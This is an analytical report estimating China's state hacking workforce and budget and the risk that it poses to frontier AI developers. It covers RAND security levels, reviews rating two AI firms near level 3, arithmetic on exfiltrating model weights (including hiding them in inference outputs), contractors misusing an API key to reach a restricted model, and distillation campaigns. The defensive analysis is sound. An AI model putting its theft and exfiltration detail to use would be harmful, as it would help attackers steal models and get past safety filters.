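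The commission also reports that 18.2% of the units in the PLA's main cyber force focus on offense, compared with 2.8% of American units. Units vary in size, so taking 18.2% of the force's 60,000 personnel, or about 11,000, doesn't give a reliable count of its offensive hackers. "Offense" here means disrupting or destroying systems, so the percentage leaves out units that only steal information.

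The largest estimate of how many people work in the apparatus is also the one with the weakest source. An October 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, says an unnamed European agency thinks China's intelligence and security operations might employ up to 600,000 people. The Namibian's *China's spy threat is growing* attributes a figure of around 600,000 to an unnamed Western intelligence official. The two estimates may well have the same origin.

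Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2023) had already spoken of "hundreds of thousands of civil intelligence officers", not counting the military. The committee oversees the British spy agencies and sees secret evidence, so its figure deserves some weight. But its announcement gave no breakdown and criticized the government for devoting too few resources to China.

### Why the figures cannot be added or compared

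Most of the people in the 600,000 figure are probably not hackers. The MSS and the police watch a population of 1.4 billion, and their foreign work includes a lot of ordinary recruiting. According to MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, Chinese agents have approached more than 20,000 people in the country on LinkedIn since 2022, which takes many hours of staff time but no hacking.

The military figure has a similar problem, because the Cyberspace Force also includes electronic and psychological warfare troops. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) describes one electronic warfare unit that has sites with 30-meter antennas for tracking and jamming satellites. Costello drew on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other public sources, but says specific numbers are hard to find.

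Adding 60,000 to 600,000 could count the same soldiers twice, since the European agency did not say whether it had included the PLA. The FBI's ratio could include people from both figures. The ratio is also an odd comparison, because the FBI mainly investigates hackers, while China's hackers break into foreign networks. It would be fairer to compare China's hackers with the staff of the NSA, Cyber Command and their contractors, but much of that headcount is secret too.

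It is also unclear who belongs to the apparatus. Foreign Policy reported in 2020 that the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu had helped the security services analyze large amounts of data. Dakota Cary told the commission that such companies may do this "begrudgingly", as a condition of doing business. Their engineers would not appear in any count of state hackers.

The PLA can also call on cyber militias, whose members have ordinary jobs at security companies and universities. The security company 360 has at least one such unit in Beijing. The commission says that outsiders don't know how many of these units exist, but that there could be thousands or even tens of thousands. The Washington Times seems to have misread that range as an estimate of the MSS's cyber staff.

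### An estimate from below

Another approach is to estimate how many people in each known organization work on foreign targets. The estimate could assume that the MSS has 30 provincial departments, each with some officers who run or support hacking abroad, and that a certain number of contractors also do this work, each with a certain number of employees.

i-Soon, with its 100 or so employees, is the best guide to the size of a contractor, although some of them worked on targets inside China. Shanghai Firetech insured only 32. The number of contractors is harder to estimate. Many of the MSS's 151 suppliers of software flaws may never break into anything. A few dozen contractors might be enough, because one can serve many agencies, as i-Soon did.

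The middle assumptions give 1,500 officers (30 × 50) and 4,800 contractor employees (120 × 100 × 40%), or 6,300 people in all. The last column shows how much that total changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers per department who work on hacking abroad | 20 | 50 | 150 | 5,400–9,300 |
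| Contractors that hack foreign targets | 30 | 120 | 300 | 2,700–13,500 |
| Employees per contractor | 30 | 100 | 150 | 2,900–8,700 |
| Share of employees working on foreign targets | 20% | 40% | 70% | 3,900–9,900 |

The total depends most on the number of contractors. It ranges from about 800 if every assumption is low to 36,000 if every one is high. Errors in different directions will partly cancel out, so 2,700–13,500 is a more reasonable range for the MSS and its contractors.

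The military is even harder to estimate. Costello's descriptions of the Cyberspace Force's five regional bases add up to about 41 offices and units, but he does not say how many people work in them. If each had 50 to 300 people working on foreign networks, the bases would add roughly 2,000 to 12,000 people. That would bring the total to about 5,000 to 26,000, not counting the separate base that runs the PLA's offensive cyber operations or any hackers the police employ directly.

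This is well below what the FBI's ratio seems to imply. Reaching 42,000 with the MSS and its contractors alone would take about 1,000 contractors with 40 people each working on foreign targets. There may be more contractors than outsiders know about, or Wray may have counted soldiers, police hackers, tool developers and criminals. The FBI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its definition of who counts, which would reveal little about its sources.

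### What it might cost

China publishes no budget for state hacking. The MSS does not disclose its spending, and the official defense budget has no line for the Cyberspace Force. The cost is also spread over dozens of provincial and city agencies, whose contract data are now a state secret. Even complete government accounts would omit some of the cost, because companies must report software flaws without payment and contractors fund speculative break-ins themselves.

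If each of the 6,300 people in the middle estimate costs $40,000 a year, including wages, an office and servers, the total cost is about $250 million a year. The $40,000 is a guess. i-Soon paid badly, while the commission says the MSS attracts top technical talent with generous benefits.

An estimate based on contract values is higher. Prosecutors say i-Soon's 2021 revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars. This estimate assumes $20 million. If 120 contractors each earned that much and 40% of it came from foreign hacking, the state would be paying them $960 million a year for that work. Adding $60 million for the MSS's own officers brings the total to about $1 billion.

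The true cost is probably closer to the lower figure. Revenue of $20 million would be about $200,000 per employee, which is hard to reconcile with such low pay. Contractors also hire each other, so adding up their revenues counts some payments twice. Halving the revenue per contractor would cut the higher estimate to about $540 million, a bigger change than any plausible error in the cost of exploits would cause.

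Exploits are a small part of the total unless the agencies buy many of the most expensive ones. At one foreign broker's advertised prices, fifty exploits for firewalls and similar devices would cost $5 million, or $100,000 each, and ten of the best iPhone exploits would cost about $60 million. Chinese agencies probably pay less, and DeSombre Bernsen finds that they get more out of each exploit by continuing to use it after the software's maker has released a fix.

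Even $1 billion would be less than a tenth of the $11.3 billion the FBI requested for 2025. The comparison makes the Chinese effort look smaller than it is, because wages are lower in China and the $1 billion excludes the PLA's spending. But it suggests that money does not limit Chinese hacking.

### Where the hackers come from

China's first well-known hackers mostly taught themselves. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, patriotic groups such as the Green Army and the Honker Union defaced foreign websites during political disputes, for example after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Before Vegas*, a 2025 study by Eugenio Benincasa for ETH Zurich, follows forty influential people from this scene. Several later started or joined security companies, where they trained younger hackers. The Honker Union claimed tens of thousands of members, but most had little skill,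 and a small core did the important work.

The state began recruiting from this scene early. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022) that the PLA was good at spotting talented hackers early on, and that the MSS soon followed by building ties with security companies and universities. He said the authorities can also force researchers to work for them.

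China's universities now supply many more people trained in cybersecurity. According to Cary (2022), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, China has standardized its cybersecurity degrees since 2015. By 2019 the government had named 11 universities as "world-class" cybersecurity schools, in a program similar to an American one. A new school in Wuhan aims to produce more than 2,500 graduates a year, and private companies help train its students in labs where they practice attack and defense. Hacking contests then help companies and agencies find the best people.

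Some universities work directly with the military. In 2017 the PLA's cyber and space force signed an agreement with six universities and three defense companies, partly to train people for "new combat forces". Shanghai Jiao Tong University has its information security school on a PLA base. But many of the cybersecurity students at these universities will go on to protect banks or phone companies, and learning to attack networks is a normal part of learning to defend them.

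Employers compete hard for the graduates. An official at China's internet regulator said in 2018 that the country produced only about 8,000 cybersecurity graduates a year, and the commission puts the shortage at about 1.4 million workers. Some of the best researchers also earn money legally by reporting flaws to foreign companies. Cary told the commission that American companies on one reporting platform paid out $44 million in 2021, about 10% of it to researchers in China.

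The graduate numbers are a rough check on the headcounts. If hackers stay in the job for ten years, a workforce of 6,300 needs about 630 recruits a year, or 8% of the 2018 graduates. A workforce of 60,000 hackers would need 6,000 a year, or three-quarters of that year's graduates. Many hackers have other degrees or none, and the number of graduates has probably grown a lot since 2018. Still, the check is another reason to think most of the PLA's 60,000 cyber personnel are not hackers.

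DeSombre Bernsen says China's supply of talent "dwarfs" that of the United States, and that China is also recruiting more in the Middle East and East Asia. She is probably right about the number of people in training. It is less clear how many become good enough to find new flaws in well-protected software, which takes years of practice as well as talent.

### How many could work on one target

A large workforce has limited use against a single well-defended target. Fifty people guessing passwords at the same company are more likely to set off an alarm than five, and all of them may still fail to get in. A difficult intrusion depends more on a few people who can find a new flaw, write a reliable exploit and move through a network unnoticed.

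If 5% of the 6,300 people in the middle estimate are that good, that would be about 315 people, or roughly ten for each provincial department. Most would already have other work. If Beijing could reassign a tenth of the 315, it would have a team of about 30. The 5% and the tenth are both guesses, but doubling both would give only about 125 people.

A team of 30 could still be formidable. Even at $200,000 a person, it would cost $6 million a year plus the price of exploits, which a state can easily afford. The greater sacrifice would be the work these people had to stop doing, such as watching foreign ministries or keeping access to military networks, so China's leaders would have to consider the new target more important than some of the old ones.

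They would also have to get the team working together, which may be hard for the MSS if its members come from several provinces. It may be easier in the PLA, where Costello says units once found flaws and built tools separately but can now share them through one base. AI agents could also let a small team do more.

International rankings also suggest that size is a poor measure of strength. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, ranked the United States first in cyber power, mainly because American forces could carry out sophisticated, precise attacks on a large scale. It expected China to remain second for at least ten years. In 2022 other experts told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China was already an equal. The American lead in the 2021 ranking clearly did not come from having more people in uniform, though the ranking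 may be out of date because China has improved since then.

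## What this capacity means for an AI developer

The argument that Chinese state hackers endanger the firms building the most advanced AI has five premises:

1. China's government wants what these firms hold.
2. Its hackers can get into the firms' systems.
3. The firms' defenses are weaker than China's best operators.
4. China could use what the hackers took.
5. No cheaper method would give China the same benefit.

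The argument is stronger for secrets like emails than for model weights. A stolen email is useful as soon as someone reads it, but stolen weights are useful only if the thief gets nearly the whole file, has the chips to run it, and couldn't have downloaded a similar model for free.

### What China wants from AI firms

There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence is interested in AI, but little of that evidence concerns model weights. The hackers known as UNC6508 looked for AI research at academic, medical and military institutions, and the US Department of War says China sought AI technology through espionage in 2024.

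In October 2026 the security firm Proofpoint described a hacking group it calls TA419, which it links to China through the group's malware, servers and targets. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that in February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join a made-up policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick recipients into giving up their passwords.

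The group targeted fewer than ten people. Proofpoint thinks the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not steal technology. The group used Anthropic's name only as bait, so the campaign is weak evidence about attacks on Anthropic itself.

AI firms also worry about spies among their applicants and staff. In a filing before its share listing, Anthropic wrote that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states could pressure employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The fake applicants may not have been Chinese, since North Koreans often use false identities to get remote jobs for the wages.

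The main reason to think that China wants model weights is their usefulness. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the temptation to steal weights to grow as models take over AI research, because such a model could help build its successors. The MSS could also immediately use a model that is good at finding software flaws. But it is unclear whether China's leaders want weights enough to take their best hackers off other work.

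### Which routes lead to which secrets

This table matches what an AI firm holds with the most practical way to get it and the closest known case:

| Secret | Most practical route | Closest known case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An edge device and then slow movement through the network, or an insider | BRICKSTORM intrusions that lasted over a year | Nobody is known to have copied such a large, closely guarded file |
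| Training methods | An insider | Linwei Ding's copying of Google documents | No evidence that the state directed him |
| Source code | An edge device or a software supplier | BRICKSTORM hackers' search for technology firms' intellectual property | Unclear how much code they got |
| Customer data | A cloud or service provider | The theft of Microsoft's signing key | AI firms may use different providers |
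| Business and policy plans | Staff email or an outside adviser's email | i-Soon's mailbox break-ins | Very little |

The evidence is best for plans and customer data, because Chinese hackers have taken similar material many times. Weights are the hardest to judge.

It is clearly possible to get into some part of an AI firm's systems. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported in September 2026 that someone had done so as part of a bug-hunting program. A state hacking team could probably find such openings too, but breaking into a service that the public uses falls far short of copying the model behind it.

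Outsiders can also use a model without obtaining its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data, but a spy in the same job could have spent those two weeks using the model to look for software flaws.

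Data centers are another possible target. A 2025 study, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found the top AI data centers vulnerable to theft of their models and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months. Co-author Edouard Harris warned that it may be impossible to upgrade dozens of sites to the necessary security level.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND judges that eight of these are probably beyond criminals but available to the most capable states. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for a weakness against another, so a firm with excellent software security could still lose its weights to an employee.

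### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. A firm at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the third category and below. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry.

The table gives examples of what each level requires. The budget for the second category comes from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which summarizes RAND's definitions.

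| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | A second login check, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, such as one person with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
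| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights stored on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model, eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. The MSS would struggle to match that alone, since it and its contractors may have only about 315 people who could handle a very difficult target. The PLA could add more people, and tools and access from earlier operations would make up for some of the shortage. This rough estimate suggests that China could run very few such operations, if any.

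A developer at level 3 has to worry about much smaller operations. A team of thirty skilled people with a few zero-days and a year to work would fit RAND's fourth category, and China could almost certainly assemble several such teams.

The levels are less precise than they look. RAND's specialists mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow down a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unreachable with existing technology.

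### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter said both firms were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Other outlets' retellings differ slightly on the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) give the same rating as Faisal. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both firms "below" level 3 in the summary but "at or below" it in the article. The harsher version may come from Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has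 studied both firms' security. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". That is her own judgment, so "at or just below" better describes what the reviews found.

Accounts differ on how the reviewers worked. Anthropic says that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. ynet says they took place at the two firms, and EconoTimes mentions RAND only as the author of the standard. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers may have missed some of its defenses and some of its weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the story, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

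Anthropic has said that it can't reliably stop the best state hackers, so the exact rating matters less than it might seem. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions, but it designed these measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's safety policy. The policy covers state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders, employees who secretly work for a state, and state hackers who develop new ways to break in.

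Anthropic's position had changed little by August 2026. According to Faisal, the company's risk report that month still treated sophisticated insiders and state hackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope", and added that no leading developer was secure enough to stop them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, notes that some of the company's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers. The reviews and Anthropic therefore disagree about the rating but agree that a determined state could break into the company's systems.

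OpenAI and Anthropic have both been hiring people with intelligence experience. Constantin, summarizing an earlier Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and a former CIA deputy director sits on its national security advisory council. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", but it was responding to the earlier article, not the December reviews.

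These hires should help most against insiders, but they will do less against a zero-day in a firewall, which calls for changes to the network. Mehta reports that Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the firms to do more.

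A requirement would address a problem, because a firm that slows down alone may fall behind, and a similar model may still be stolen from a competitor. A safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but says the whole field has to adopt it.

Level 5 is further away. Thiergart and colleagues want to make it available by 2028 or 2029, and some of the work, such as building secure facilities and designing new chips, takes years. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could exist before it is available. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, which suggests both firms take the problem seriously but does not commit either of them to paying for Level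 5.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each is stored in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the developer lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the network, sending the same file would take 1,000 days.

| Speed | 1 terabyte of weights | 1 gigabyte of code and documents |
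|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| 21 gigabytes a day | 47 days | About an hour |
| 5 gigabytes a day | 200 days | About 5 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 1 day |

The PLA hackers known as APT1 reached roughly the second speed when they took 6.5 terabytes from one organization in ten months. At that speed, they could easily have copied a modern model if nobody had limited or noticed the transfer.

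At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, hackers who stayed for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would get only 39% of the file, and a model missing most of its numbers is practically useless. APT1's longest known stay, 1,764 days, would be long enough to copy all of it, but the model would be almost three years old by the end of the transfer.

A thief could first shrink the file by storing each number in half a byte. This would halve the transfer time, usually with only a small loss of quality, but the thief would have to do the conversion on the victim's computers. The limit also has to cover all the machines together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time, too quickly for anyone to react.

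A limit of 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a day may work for computers that only researchers use, but not for servers that answer customers, which send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. Hackers who controlled these servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that hackers could steal a 1-terabyte model this way in about a day if the servers send out 1,000 gigabytes daily. They propose checking whether the model would have produced each answer, which would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so it has yet to be shown to work on much larger ones.

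RAND's specialists disagreed about the value of limiting outgoing data. Some thought limits would stop thefts without interfering with normal use, while others expected them to be disruptive and ineffective. The arithmetic supports the first view where a strict limit is practical. But such a limit cannot stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive, so RAND's higher security levels also include guards, a ban on unauthorized devices and tests of employees' integrity.

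None of this protects training methods very well. A gigabyte can hold a lot of source code and many thousands of pages of text, and it could be transferred within a day under even the strictest limit in the table. An engineer can also remember the main idea behind a new training technique. RAND points out that more people need to know about training methods than need to copy weights, so restricting access is harder too.

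### Whether China could use a stolen model

China has less access to advanced AI chips than the United States does, and some people doubt that it could make full use of a stolen model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the related view that good test results don't prove China has solved its problems with computing power and infrastructure.

A shortage of chips matters much less for running a model than for training one. The 1-terabyte model would fit in the memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte chips, with a little room to spare. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, or less than $5,000 per billion. Running a stolen model for a few hundred state hackers would take a tiny fraction of China's computing power, far less than offering it to the public.

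Chinese engineers would also know how to run a stolen model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. A company that can build and run a model of that size would have little trouble running a stolen one with a trillion parameters.

A chip shortage makes theft more attractive, because the weights contain the results of training that China would otherwise have to pay for itself. But the weights don't contain the methods for training the next model, so they lose value as better models come out. Stolen training methods could stay useful longer if they helped Chinese firms get more out of each chip.

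### Whether distillation is good enough

The best objection to this argument is that China can copy American models more easily through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and requires no break-in. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, names six companies that do this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies get around American firms' regional restrictions by using a gray market of middlemen called "transfer stations".

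The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. This is probably an exaggeration, since large models train on trillions of tokens and the billions from distillation would be a small share, even if unusually valuable. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's earlier count of about 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

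The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The general finding still seems sound, because Anthropic had already published similar evidence about three of the six companies.

Distillation can also be quick. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released just over five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5. For a company that wants a competitive product, distillation is cheaper than stealing weights and much less likely to lead to arrests.

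An intelligence service would gain less from distillation. The copy is an approximation, and it can learn only from answers the American firm is willing to give. Fable 5, for instance, has the same weights as the more restricted Mythos 5 but comes with filters that block more requests, so someone distilling it would get few answers about the most dangerous kinds of hacking. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the filters and could retrain the model if it still refused.

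Distillation also doesn't work on models that outsiders can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and producing data, but that the company says it has no plans to release. To get such a model, China would have to steal it or match it independently.

### Whether Chinese models are close enough

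China may also have little need to steal models if its own are nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about AI, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. The gap may have shrunk between June and December, or the two men may have been measuring different things.

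Because free models are three months behind, a thief who takes longer than that to copy a released model may finish when a free one is just as good. Copying 1 terabyte in 90 days requires about 11 gigabytes a day, so a limit of 5 gigabytes a day would remove most of the reason to try.

The average gap in capability between models can understate the gap in a particular skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that open-weight models still trail closed ones at cyber tasks, though the gap is narrowing. Even a short lead could be valuable to a hacking agency, because its model could find a new flaw in widely used software that other models may not find for months.

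Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models on both sides. American firms use some of theirs internally, and China may have good ones too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume China doesn't. If China does have good unreleased models, it has less reason to steal American ones.

Stealing a model that anyone can pay to use is probably a poor use of China's best hackers, because China can distill the model or use free Chinese alternatives. Distillation and free models are much weaker substitutes for a restricted hacking model, an unreleased research model or the methods behind them, so a developer with limited time and money should protect those first.

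### Why there is no known theft

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading AI model. Models have leaked, including an early one from Meta in 2023, but not through any known state operation. Ding took documents from Google, but no weights. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview could use it but not copy it.

The lack of a known case is only modest evidence of safety. Chinese hackers have stayed in other companies' networks for years before anyone noticed, and a company that discovered a theft might have reasons to keep quiet. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of never become public.

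An intelligence service could also use a stolen model to find software flaws for years without releasing anything that looked like it. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official at one AI lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The story comes secondhand from Edouard Harris, who also co-wrote the study of data centers, but his objection to the official's reasoning is sound.

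The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against a theft of Claude's weights, since a company that had the weights would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts to query Claude. But the MSS might keep stolen weights to itself, or share them with only one company.

How much the lack of public reports should lower an estimate that China has stolen a leading model depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose the initial estimate is 20%, and a theft would have had a 50% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 11%. If the chance of hearing about a theft were only 20%, the estimate would fall to about 17%. Both starting figures are guesses. A developer can make a better estimate than outsiders by checking how much data has left its own network, provided it has kept the logs for long enough.
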